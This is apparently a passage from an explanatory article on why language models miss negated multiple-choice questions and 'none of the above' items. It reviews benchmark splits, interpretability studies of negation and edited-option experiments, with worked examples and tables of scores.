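The model scores lower on negated questions in both subjects, but 11 points higher on them overall. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because history makes up 80% of the negated questions but only 40% of the others, and the model is much better at history.

The overall gap is the sum of a format part and a content part:

gap = Σ *n*(*N* − *O*) + Σ (*n* − *o*)*O*

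For each subject, *N* is the score on negated questions and *O* is the score on other questions. The subject's share of all negated questions is *n*, and its share of all other questions is *o*. The first sum is the average difference within subjects, here −5. The second measures the effect of the uneven mix of subjects and equals (0.8 − 0.4) × 80 + (0.2 − 0.6) × 40 = 16, so the total is 11.

At least some of GPT-4's 7.65-point gap on the Korean test, and probably most of it, arises within the four broad subject categories rather than from the uneven spread of negated questions across them. GPT-4's published scores were 63.7% in the humanities and social sciences, 60.0% in science and technology, 57.7% in applied science and 58.7% in the rest. If the categories were the same size and negation made no difference within any of them, the uneven spread would produce a gap of roughly 0.9 points.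 Whatever the sizes of the categories, the spread alone could not produce a gap of more than 6.0 points, the difference between the highest and lowest category scores.

This doesn't refute Son and colleagues' explanation, because each category combines very different subjects, and even a single subject contains both factual questions and calculations. In accounting, for example, an examiner might ask which item is NOT a financial asset, but would probably phrase a calculation positively. But the explanation has to hold at this finer level, and the category figures don't show whether it does.

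Other causes could produce the same pattern. As the previous section described, writers of negated questions tend to make the false statement too obvious. Son and colleagues' selection method could also have contributed, because they built the test from the questions in a much larger collection that human test-takers most often got wrong. People may have missed some of the negated questions because they overlooked the "not", even though the content was easy. A model that noticed the negation would then find these questions easier than the rest of the test. The selection may have favoured negated questions, since they make up only 15% of the full collection but at least 19% of every category in the test. However, the two sets also contain different proportions of each subject, which may explain some of this difference.

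The mix of subjects may help explain why the Sinhala results show the opposite pattern. SinhalaMMLU has no mathematics, because Sri Lankan mathematics papers don't use multiple-choice questions, so it lacks a large set of hard, positively worded mathematics questions that would lower the comparison group's scores. The absence of mathematics can't fully explain the pattern, since the Chinese benchmark includes mathematics and most models still scored lower on its negated questions.

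### Newer evidence

The chat models in these four splits all date from 2024 or earlier. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Mantha, 2026), published in November 2026, provides a more recent result on MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. It counts a question as negated if it contains "except", "not", "false", "incorrect" or "least". Negated questions made up 19.8% of the 3,842 test questions.

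Mantha used the language model Qwen3-8B only to turn text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the text, and not to answer questions as a chat model would. The model processed each question and each option separately. Two small networks, trained on past exam questions, then adjusted the vectors, and the system chose the option whose vector was closest to the question's. It got 34.9% of the negated questions right and 48.7% of the others.

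Two smaller language models in the same role also produced gaps: 5.3 points for Qwen3.5-0.8B and 8.3 points for Granite-4.2-3B. The system built on Qwen3-8B scored highest of the three overall but lowest on negated questions. Mantha did not test the cause, but suggests that a question about what is not true of a disease may still get a vector close to that of the disease. The true statements would then match the question best, even though the correct answer is the false statement.

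This is a plausible weakness of a system that chooses by similarity, and it is weak evidence of how Qwen3-8B would do if asked the questions directly. The subjects of the negated questions could also contribute to the gap. The classifier did worst on some subjects, such as dentistry, where it scored 37.6%, compared with about 49.5% elsewhere. But dentistry alone can't account for the gap, which was almost 14 points. Even if every negated question were about dentistry and no other question were, the gap would be about 12 points.

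In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to separate negation statistically from other features of a question. They gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 369,837 multiple-choice and open-ended queries from 13 datasets. They generated six paraphrases of each query and sorted the queries into three levels of risk by how many paraphrases GPT-4o answered wrongly. A language model also labelled each query for 17 features, such as negation, vagueness and complicated clauses.

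With the other features held constant, negated queries had 36% higher odds of falling into a riskier level. The simple correlation between negation and risk was only 0.028, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the apparent size of the effect depends heavily on what the analyst adjusts for. Watson and colleagues treat their results as associations, since negated queries may still differ from others in ways that the 17 features don't capture.

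Today's best models score far higher overall than the models in the four splits, but they could still have a problem with negation that only a separate score for negated questions would reveal. On the Chinese benchmark, where 10.7% of the questions are negated, a model could score 95% overall by correctly answering all the non-negated questions but only 53% of the negated ones.

### From splits to matched forms

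Splitting a benchmark into negated and other questions is useful for monitoring how a model does on negated questions as examiners write them, and developers can investigate a large drop. They can also use the split to compare models, because every model answers the same questions. If one model scores 14 points lower on the negated questions and another scores no lower, the first model's drop can't be due only to those questions being harder for every model. But the first model might still be weak in the subjects where negation is common, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the ability to handle the wording.

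Koto and colleagues broke the results down by subject, which removes part of the confound. But within geography, for example, the negated questions may still cover easier material than the others. Sorting questions more finely, by topic, difficulty or type of reasoning, adjusts only for differences that someone has recorded. Larger benchmarks don't solve the problem either, because they shrink the margin of error without making the negated questions any more similar to the rest.

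Matched forms avoid the problem by asking the same model for the same fact with and without negation, like the plain and negated bat items earlier. Neither the subject nor an unusually obvious answer makes the negated version easier. Two studies from 2026 make this kind of comparison. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* converts existing questions into controlled pairs, and *How Language Models Process Negation* compares accuracy on positive and negative prompts. If a model reliably answers the positive version of a question correctly but misses the negated version, ignorance of the subject is not a good explanation.

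## Why would a model that knows a fact miss the negated question?

Suppose a model knows that sparrows, owls and ducks are birds and that bats are not. If a test asks which of these animals is NOT a bird, the model could still choose the sparrow, for at least four reasons. The link between "bird" and "sparrow" may be strong enough to outweigh the "not". The model may sort the animals correctly but then pick one that fits the category, as most questions require, instead of one that doesn't. It may settle on the bat but fail to give the response the instructions call for. Or the wording may have another reasonable reading, under which the "wrong" answer makes sense.

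All four causes lead to the same lost point. Comparing matched forms of a question can narrow down the cause, especially when researchers also examine what happens inside the model.

### Early models that ignored "not"

Allyson Ettinger showed in 2020 that BERT, an early language model, mostly ignored negation when it filled in missing words (cited in Tan and Blanco, 2026, *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*). Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) found in *Language models are not naysayers* that larger models that generate text, such as GPT-3 and InstructGPT, were also often insensitive to whether a sentence contained a negation.

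If a model overlooks the negation in a two-option question, it gets the question wrong exactly when it would have answered the plain version correctly. A bigger model that knows more of the plain answers could therefore do worse. In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) built NeQA, a set of 1,718 two-option negated questions, mostly by rewriting existing ones. One original question asks what pushing on a pedal is an example of, with "force" as the answer and "speed" as the distractor. When "is" becomes "isn't", "speed" becomes the correct answer.

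With a simple prompt, accuracy on NeQA fell as models grew in three of the four model families. With better prompts or stronger families, it fell and then rose, or rose throughout. Zhang and colleagues explain this by splitting the task into two skills, answering the plain question and recognising the negation. A simplified formula shows how the skills combine. Let *q* be the share of plain questions that a model gets right, and let *u* be the share of negated questions on which it reverses its answer. If the two are independent, then

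accuracy on negated questions = *uq* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *q*).

When *u* is zero, a model that improves from 60% to 90% on plain questions drops from 40% to 10% on negated ones. When *u* is above one half, knowing more raises the negated score, and a model with 90% on both skills reaches 82%. In the GPT-3 models, accuracy on plain questions rose steadily with size. The ability to tell negated questions from plain ones stayed low and then jumped, so extra knowledge lowered the negated scores until the jump.

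These results are good evidence that knowledge can lower a model's score on negated questions, but not of how often it does. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 100 questions, which they chose from those whose plain versions larger models answered better, to make the trend easier to see. Some of the questions are also odd, such as "Child does not want?", where the answer marked correct is "marriage" and the distractor is "love".

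### When the topic outweighs the "not"

More recent models do react to the word "not". *How Language Models Process Negation*, published in 2026, measured this reaction separately from accuracy in six models with roughly 7 billion parameters each (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The researchers wrote 162 questions in four phrasings, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the model has to continue "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The researchers compared the model's scores for "frog" and "dog" as the next word. These scores, called logits, determine how probable each word is.

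A model gets the positive prompt right if "frog" scores higher than "dog", and the negative prompt right if "dog" scores higher. Sensitivity is the share of prompt pairs in which the negation shifts the gap between the scores towards "dog", whether or not "dog" ends up ahead. If "frog" leads by 5 points on the positive prompt and by 1 point on the negative one, the negation has shifted the gap in the right direction, but the model still answers "frog".

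| Model | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | Sensitivity | Negative accuracy with later attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

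The choice of example words doesn't explain the result. When the researchers averaged the scores of several suitable answers to each prompt, Llama-3.1 correctly answered 95.5% of the positive prompts and 54.6% of the negative ones, with a sensitivity of 98.8%.

The high sensitivity shows that the model is not ignoring the negation, although an accuracy of about 50% on a choice between two words looks like guessing. OLMo-2's training history also points to a bias. Its accuracy on negative prompts fell sharply early in training and later recovered, so at one stage it systematically preferred the positive answer.

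To find the source of the errors, the researchers traced how Llama-3.1 processes a prompt. The model has 32 layers, which process the text one after another. Each contains attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another's. By about layer 4, information about the "not" has reached the word it negates. Around layer 14, attention carries a representation of the whole phrase, such as "not a gas", to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. This raises the scores of words that fit the phrase, such as "solid". The researchers found such promoted words for more than 80% of the prompts, and found the negated idea itself among the most suppressed words for more than 30%. The model therefore seems to process negation more by constructing the opposite idea than by suppressing the negated one.

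Around layer 17, other attention heads counteract this and raise the score of words that are merely related to the topic, such as "frog" for "amphibian". The researchers disabled attention from a chosen layer onwards by cutting off the end of the prompt from nearly all earlier words. With the best choice of layer, Llama-3.1's accuracy on negative prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%.

This is direct evidence for association with the topic, because disabling the suspected components improved the answers. But even with the most favourable layer, the improvement closes less than 40% of the gap between Llama-3.1's accuracy on negative and positive questions. The six models were base models, without the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

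Assistants also have this problem. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, from October 2026, covers eight of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Its dataset has 105,048 pairs of questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Some pairs are about an image or a supporting text. The models answered in their own words. Whenever a model answered the plain question correctly, the researchers checked whether its answer changed for the negated one.

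Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in only 28.9% of cases and Gemma 3 27B in 62.6%, the lowest and highest rates of the eight models. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in 60.3% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 48.0%, so GPT-5.6 Luna repeated an answer like "Madrid" more often than it replaced it. Larger versions of Gemma 3 did better, with rates of 39.1% at 4 billion parameters, 47.4% at 12 billion and 62.6% at 27 billion. When the models changed their answers, 87–98% of the new answers were of the right kind, such as another city.

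The models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. If they had used the original answer to work out what to exclude, one would expect the opposite. Similarly, some of the best candidates on the optometry exam seem to have overlooked the word "LEAST".

In Gemma 3 12B, which the researchers examined most closely, negation weakens the retrieval of "Madrid", keeps the information that the answer should be a city, and promotes a default alternative such as "Paris". The model can still give the excluded answer if the retrieval is weakened too little, or if the default is itself the excluded answer. One attention head normally gives 36–38% of its attention to words like "Spain", which help the model retrieve the answer. Negation cut this share to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only to 17.2% when it repeated its original answer. Doubling the effect of negation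 on a selected set of neurons corrected about 41% of the repeated answers.

The researchers then trained the model to react more strongly to negation when it was more confident in the original answer. Its answers changed in 96.6% of cases instead of 58.1% on the source used for training, and in 85.0% instead of 46.9% on five others. Its average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%. Because the training targeted the reaction to negation rather than new facts, this supports the view that the model already knew the facts but didn't correct its answers strongly enough for negation.

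The two studies agree that "not" reduces the support for the original answer without always overcoming it. They differ on why. One blames later attention heads that push the answer back up, and the other blames a correction that is too weak from the start. They used different models and tasks, so both could be right. (Mantha's untested explanation for the medical system's errors is another form of association with the topic.)

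The percentages from the free-text study don't translate into multiple-choice scores, because any city except Madrid answers the question about Spain, whereas a typical negated item has one acceptable option and three wrong ones. Listing options could help a model by supplying alternatives, or mislead it with attractive distractors. The researchers wrote a version closer to an exam item, which told models to choose the incorrect option, but left it out of the final dataset.

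### Reversing the criterion

Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, tested that kind of instruction on older models. They took 500 questions from each of four sets on science and common sense, and kept only the correct answer and one distractor for each question. They asked models to pick the correct option in one task and the incorrect option in the other. With only two options, a model that can identify the correct one has all the knowledge it needs to identify the incorrect one.

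All seven models, from the GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families, did worse on all four sets when they had to name the incorrect option. The gap was smaller for larger models. Models with 7 or 13 billion parameters often scored below 50%, even with ten worked examples in the prompt. Confusion alone would produce scores of about 50%, so lower scores suggest that these models tended to choose the correct option. Balepur and colleagues suspect that training text explains why right answers are right far more often than why wrong answers are wrong.

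Most of the question stems were the same positive ones in both tasks, so trouble parsing a negated stem can't be the main explanation. The result could come from a failure to reverse the criterion, or from choosing options by their association with the topic, because the correct option is usually the one most closely linked to the question. The scores can't show which explanation is right.

The models' written reasoning gives a better clue. Balepur and colleagues examined 50 failed attempts in which the three largest models explained their choice. In most, the model either made a reasoning error or gave an explanation that did not match the task, such as arguing that an option was correct when it was supposed to show that the option was incorrect. Those mismatches look like a failure to reverse the criterion. They were especially common when the question itself contained a "not", such as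 "What would Grace not do?", because the model then had to reverse the criterion twice.

### Turning a judgement into a response

A model can also judge the content correctly and still give the wrong reply. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions and then judge their own answers. With the ordinary instruction, they asked whether the proposed answer was correct, with "Yes" or "No" as the reply. For the same answer, they also asked whether it was incorrect, or kept the original question but specified that "No" meant correct.

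The researchers compared the model's stated verdict with a prediction from its internal state, the long list of numbers in its last layer just before it replies. They averaged these numbers separately for correct and incorrect answers, and used the direction from one average to the other as a scale of correctness. This scale is unreliable by itself because the internal state also changes with the instruction. They therefore compared the states for the same answer under different instructions, found the few directions in which the instructions shifted the states, and removed those directions from the scale. They call the result the isolated judgement.

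The table shows how well each measure separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers used none of these four instructions to identify the directions they removed.

| Instruction | Stated verdict | Original scale | Isolated judgement |
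|---|---|---|---|
| "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 |
| "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 |
| 0 means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 |
| Is the answer incorrect? | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 |

Compared with the ordinary question, the verdict lost an average of 0.127 across these four instructions, while the isolated judgement lost only 0.024. Jang and colleagues also examined cases where a model's verdict on the negated question contradicted its verdict on the ordinary one. They fitted a version of the scale to the model's own ordinary verdicts, then applied it to the internal states from the negated question. It still matched the ordinary verdicts, at 0.953, so the judgement seems to have stayed the same while the reply changed.

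The disruption appears in the later layers. Halfway through the layers, the original scale works about equally well for the ordinary question, the negated question and the version in which "No" means correct (0.78 to 0.79). Nine-tenths of the way through, it reaches 0.813 for the ordinary question but only 0.632 and 0.648 for the other two. The shortcut heads in the amphibian experiment are also in the middle to later layers, but nobody has shown that the same components cause the disruption.

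Replies that contradicted their usual meaning damaged the scale most. Replacing "Yes" and "No" with the letters A and B made almost no difference, even when the letters were swapped. This cause may therefore matter less for ordinary multiple-choice items, where the letters are neutral labels, than for yes/no questions.

A scale fitted using an answer key might pick up information that the model never uses. Jang and colleagues partly answer this objection. When they pushed the model's internal state towards "correct" on the scale, its verdict moved in the same direction in all 14 combinations of model and dataset for the ordinary question. However, they tested only two-way judgements with very short replies, on models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their results show that a usable judgement can exist alongside a wrong verdict, but not how often this explains a missed exam question.

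### When the wording has two readings

"Is it not correct that Savir might be at the party?" is a poor test of negation, because many people would answer "Yes" to agree that Savir might be there. Under the literal reading, "Yes" means the statement is not correct. "Is it incorrect that Savir might be at the party?" avoids the ambiguity.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on questions negated either with a prefix ("incorrect" or "invalid") or with "not" ("not correct" or "not valid"). Each question gave a premise, such as that Savir will probably be at the party, and asked whether a conclusion followed. The models scored 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not", although the premise, conclusion and expected answer were the same, and 25 of them did better with the prefix. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell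 from 78.5% with the prefix to 17.5% with "not", and its share of "Yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%.

Gemma 4 12B answered "Is it not correct that ...?" almost exactly as it answered "Is it correct that ...?". It scored 13.7% on the "not" questions. That score and its share of "Yes" answers imply that it answered "Yes" for about 92% of the valid inferences and 30% of the invalid ones, compared with 97% and 27% for questions without negation. A habit of answering "Yes" can't fully explain the low score. Eleven of the 15 question templates contain valid inferences, for which the answer to the negated question is "No", so a model that always answered "Yes" would score about 27%.

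That could mean the model read the question as a request for agreement, or that it failed to act on the "not". The first explanation is more likely for Gemma 4 12B, because it correctly answered 77.6% of the questions with "incorrect" or "invalid", so it could handle a reversed criterion. But ambiguity doesn't explain every result. "Is it not probable that ...?" can also invite agreement, yet the models averaged 56.5% on it, compared with 29.2% on "Does it not follow that ...?". Perhaps models have seen the second phrase more often as a rhetorical question, but Hasan and colleagues didn't test this.

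Their unambiguous questions can't measure the effect of negation on accuracy either, because the usual right answer changed along with the wording. Accuracy fell from roughly 69% on questions with "correct" or "valid", where the answer was usually "Yes", to 52.3% on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid", where it was usually "No". Many of the models favoured one of these answers regardless of the logic, and only nine of the 29 scored above 50% both on questions where "Yes" was right and on questions where "No" was right. Comparing "incorrect" with "not correct" avoids this problem because the right answer stays the same.

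The form of a negation also seems to matter in training. Tan and Blanco gave small models extra training in predicting whether the next sentence of a text would contain a negation. On a reading test about negation, BERT's accuracy rose from 46.8% to 50.1% when the negations in training were parts of words, as in "uncomfortable", but only to 48.3% when they were separate words such as "not". This is another reason not to treat all negations as interchangeable, though it doesn't explain the much larger gap in the logic test.

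"Which of these animals is NOT a bird?" has no rhetorical reading, so this kind of ambiguity can't explain errors on a well-written exam item. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is less clear-cut. In the free-text study, GPT-5.6 Luna screened the questions for grammar, ambiguity and changes of meaning, which removed 17% of them, and three people checked a sample. But Luna was instructed not to reject a question just because it was unusual in conversation. Hardly anyone would ask for a city that is not the capital of Spain, so a model that answers "Madrid" may be treating the "not" as a mistake in the question.

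### Does written-out reasoning close the gap?

Models can often answer hard questions better if they write out their reasoning first. In the older experiments, this reduced the trouble with negation but did not reliably remove it. When Zhang and colleagues added worked examples with step-by-step reasoning to the NeQA prompts, larger models did better than smaller ones in all four model families. That reverses the worst trend, but it doesn't show that models did as well on the negated questions as on the plain ones.

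Balepur and colleagues found that reasoning had a mixed effect on how well models chose the incorrect option. It helped in ten of 12 comparisons for LLaMA-2, two of four for GPT-3.5 and none of 12 for Falcon. Even with reasoning, every model did better at choosing the correct option. However, the worked examples did not use the easiest method, which is to find the correct option and then name the other one. A model free to reason in its own way might have done better.

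Most of the 2026 evidence concerns quick answers. The amphibian experiment scored the next word, and Jang and colleagues used verdicts of one word or a short sentence. Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could and ran the open model gpt-oss-120b at its lowest reasoning setting. It still scored 25 points lower with "not correct" or "not valid" than with "incorrect" or "invalid". The free-text study's main results give one overall rate each for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, without comparing different amounts of reasoning.

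So these experiments don't establish whether current models still have a gap when they reason at length. There is good reason to expect a smaller one. If a usable judgement exists halfway through the layers and the error arises later, a model could write down that a sparrow is a bird, and therefore not the answer, before choosing an option. Reasoning would help less with "Is it not correct that ...?", because the question has two readings and a model can reason correctly from the one the test's author did not intend.

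## What do "none of the above" and "all of the above" do to model scores?

Language models score much lower when "none of the above" is the correct answer, but only a little lower when it is a wrong one. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions. The average score was 73.8% on the original questions, 67.4% when "none of the above" replaced a wrong option and 35.0% when it replaced the right one. Students also do worse when "none of the above" is correct, but in the experiment described earlier their scores fell by about 20 points, compared with 39 for the models.

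A model that has learned the right answer to a question should be able to detect when that answer is missing from the options. Models often fail to do this, for at least four possible reasons. They may have memorised answers that they can't use once the familiar option is gone. They may pick the best option listed without checking whether it is correct. They may have learned that "none of the above" is seldom correct. Or the edited question may still have a defensible answer among the remaining options, in which case the question is flawed.

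### Three ways to edit a question

Researchers usually make "none of the above" and "all of the above" questions by editing existing ones, and the result depends heavily on which option they change. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia.

| Edit | Options | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Sydney; Canberra; Melbourne; Perth | Canberra |
| Replace the key | Sydney; Melbourne; Perth; none of the above | None of the above |
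| Replace a distractor | Sydney; Canberra; Melbourne; none of the above | Canberra |
| Add "all of the above" | Sydney; Canberra; Melbourne; Perth; all of the above | Canberra |

If "none of the above" replaces the correct answer, Canberra, a model that can recall Canberra without seeing it listed can still reject the other three cities. A model that only picks Canberra as the most plausible option may not reliably reject Perth once Canberra is gone.

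Replacing a distractor with "none of the above" can make an item easier, because a model that never chooses "none of the above" guesses among three options instead of four, which raises its chance of success from 25% to 33%.

*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tests models on clinical questions about images. One version adds "None of the options is correct" to the existing options, and another replaces the right answer with it. The paper includes the second version because a clinician's list of possible answers may not contain the right one.

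### Scores of 28 models on MMLU

Tam and colleagues first looked for questions that would still make sense after the edit. They gave GPT-4o criteria and worked examples and asked it to judge each question. A suitable question had to have one exact, verifiable answer, and its options could not form a natural sequence. GPT-4o accepted about 73% of the questions in the average science or mathematics subject and about 50% in the average social science.

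In this screening, GPT-4o's judgements agreed with human judgements on only 72.4% of a sample of 200 questions. Tam and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for the same comparison. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it can't be higher than the raw agreement, and at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

The models reasoned step by step before answering. The table shows a selection of their scores.

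| Model | Original | "None of the above" as distractor | "None of the above" as key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.4% | 86.2% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.1% | 85.5% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8% | 85.2% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.2% | 82.8% | 48.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 88.0% | 82.1% | 38.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2% | 76.0% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 71.8% | 31.6% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 57.2% | 56.8% | 12.1% |

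When the option was the correct answer, 20 of the 28 models lost between 30 and 50 points. DeepSeek-V3 lost 25, and Claude 3 Haiku lost almost 60 even though it had started at 80.2%.

When "none of the above" replaced one of the distractors, all 28 models scored lower, by an average of 6.4 points, so models do sometimes choose it when the right answer is on the list. Their scores still correlated at 0.98 with their scores on the original questions, which Tam and colleagues take to mean that models treat "none of the above" much like any other wrong option. But the correlation shows only that the models kept almost the same order, not whether their scores fell.

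Losses were much smaller in mathematics than in most other subjects. When "none of the above" was the correct answer, scores fell by 18% in college mathematics and 20% in high school mathematics, compared with 66% in business ethics and 61% in human ageing. (The paper's abstract gives smaller figures, 14.6% for mathematics and 48.1% for business ethics, but the contrast is the same.) Tam and colleagues suggest that a model facing a mathematics problem calculates the answer and then looks for it among the options. If it isn't there, "none of the above" is the obvious choice. In business ethics, a model is more likely to compare the options with one another and pick the best one, even when none is correct.

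The edit also made the items better at separating strong models from weak ones. Tam and colleagues measured discrimination as the share of the top 27% of models that answered an item correctly, minus the share of the bottom 27% that did. In science and mathematics, the average rose from 0.374 to 0.469 when the option was the correct answer and to 0.403 when it was a distractor. In the humanities, it rose from 0.305 to 0.350 and 0.325, respectively. Reliability stayed high in all conditions.

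These figures make the edited test look better, but they don't show what it measures. In the version where "none of the above" replaces the key, it is the correct answer to every item. If some models are more likely than others to choose that option, their scores will differ across items, and the test will look consistent and discriminating even if all the models know the same facts.

### When removing the answer leaves another one

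Tam and colleagues use an MMLU question to show how the replacement can go wrong. The question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure characteristic of its kind. The options are a zygote, a blastocyst, an embryo and a fetus, and the correct answer is marked as "a fetus".

If "none of the above" replaces "a fetus", the options still include "an embryo", the stage just before a fetus. "None of the above" is strictly correct, because the definition describes a fetus. But people who take multiple-choice tests learn to choose the best answer available, and an embryo fits the description far better than a zygote does. A model that can define a fetus correctly could reasonably choose "an embryo", and so could a model that confuses the two stages. The scorer marks both wrong, so we can't tell from the answer which model could define a fetus.

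The rule against options that form a sequence excludes this item. It also excludes a question about which size of cannula to use, because the next size becomes the sensible choice when the correct one is removed.

*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) estimated how common such questions are by training a classifier to find questions where the second-best option becomes correct if the best one is removed. One example asks for the best definition of media convergence. The correct answer is the merging of different media into one digital format, but without it, the option about media outlets combining into large corporations would be acceptable. The classifier flagged 20.3% of the questions in MMLU and between 3% and 5% of those in three other tests. *WiCkeD* left all the flagged questions unchanged.

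The classifier caught 98.9% of these items when they compared it with their own labels, but some still got through. One of their sample prompts includes a question about which human activity will help decrease air pollution, and "none of the above" is marked correct even though "driving a hybrid car" is an option. That item was a worked example, so models saw a dubious use of "none of the above" just before they answered.

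WiCkeD replaces a random option with "none of the above", so that is the correct answer in only about a quarter of the edited four-option items. Across six benchmarks, 18 open models lost an average of 12.2 points, with individual losses from 7.3 to 19.7. Tam and colleagues' results would predict a roughly similar loss of about 14.5 points, based on losses of 38.8 points on a quarter of the items and 6.4 points on the rest (0.25 × 38.8 + 0.75 × 6.4). The effect therefore seems to persist after a serious attempt to remove ambiguous items.

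In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct, and 68 questions passed. Without that check, a model with perfect medical knowledge might have lost up to 32 points because of flawed questions.

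All six models scored lower on the edited versions of those 68 questions, even when they reasoned step by step:

- DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, a loss of six questions.
- OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 95.6% to 79.4%, a loss of 11 questions.
- Llama 3.3 70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%, a loss of 26 questions.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each answered between 18 and 25 fewer questions correctly, but the article's text and table disagree about which model had which drop. The sample is small, with margins of error of up to about ten percentage points either way. Still, ambiguity does not plausibly explain a drop of 26 correct answers on 68 questions that a clinician had approved.

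Near-correct distractors are a much bigger concern for *None of the Others*, the study with the largest losses. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) used a text search to drop questions whose options already included phrases such as "all of the above", but they did not look for near-correct distractors. They kept 13,346 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, so most items like the one about the fetus probably stayed in. Models lost between 10% and 92.5% of their original accuracy, depending on the model and the test.

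Elhady and colleagues' classifier suggests that about a fifth of MMLU's questions have a defensible second-best answer. If so, a model that always chose that answer could lose around 20 points without any gap in its knowledge. This ambiguity could explain most of o3-mini's drop on the English MMLU in Sánchez Salido and colleagues' results (89% to 65%), but not most of the drop for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (86% to 40%) or GPT-3.5 (66% to 9%).

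Percentage losses can also mislead when a model starts near the chance score. Llama 2 7B lost 27.5% of its accuracy on the same test, almost the same as o3-mini, but it had started at only 40%. DeepSeek-R1-70B had the smallest percentage loss, which Sánchez Salido and colleagues treat as a sign of stronger reasoning. But even after the edit, o3-mini scored higher than DeepSeek-R1-70B on every version of both their tests.

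### Have the models memorised the answers?

Sánchez Salido and colleagues designed their edit to separate reasoning from memory. A model that saw a question during training may associate it with the words of the right answer. The edited version omits those words, so the association no longer matches any option. Bedi and colleagues likewise argue that a model that is reasoning should score the same, because the medical facts have not changed.

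However, memorisation explains the loss only if the memory is so weak that the model can pick the right answer when it is listed but can't recall it when it isn't. A model that has firmly memorised "Canberra" can rule out Sydney, Melbourne and Perth.

If memorised questions were the main cause, losses should be much smaller on questions that models have never seen. Sánchez Salido and colleagues compared the public MMLU with 950 unpublished university-entrance questions from UNED, a Spanish university. Models lost an average of 57% of their accuracy on the English MMLU and 50% on the Spanish questions. Memorisation could explain the smaller loss on the Spanish questions, but the two tests also differ in subjects and difficulty. Because the Spanish questions were unpublished, most of the 50% loss on them must come from something other than memorisation.

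Sánchez Salido and colleagues also used professional translations, which models are less likely to have seen than the originals. They describe larger losses on the original versions as evidence of memorisation, but in their results the average loss was slightly larger on the translations. On MMLU, models lost 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish translation. On the UNED questions, they lost 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English translation.

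The results by subject fit Tam and colleagues' explanation better. After correction for guessing, o3-mini scored 0.98 on the English version of UNED's mathematics questions before and after the edit. Its score fell from 0.85 to 0.26 in psychology and from 0.65 to 0.05 in literature. All of these questions were unpublished, so exposure to them can't explain the contrast. The model seems to do well where it can work out an answer without looking at the options. But a second-best answer is more likely to be defensible in psychology and literature, and nobody checked these items for that.

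### Do models choose the least wrong option?

A model can do well on ordinary multiple-choice questions by ranking the right option above the others, without determining that any option is true. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models work this way.

They began with knowledge questions from MMLU and from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance questions. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in every possible order of the options. This rules out lucky guesses and a preference for particular letters. Each model therefore scores 100% on its own set before the edits, and any error after an edit is a drop from that score.

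When "none of the above" replaced the right answer, GPT-4o chose it for only 60.3% of its MMLU questions. GPT-4o mini chose it for 43.6%, GPT-3.5 for 23.7% and Llama 3 70B for 22.6%.

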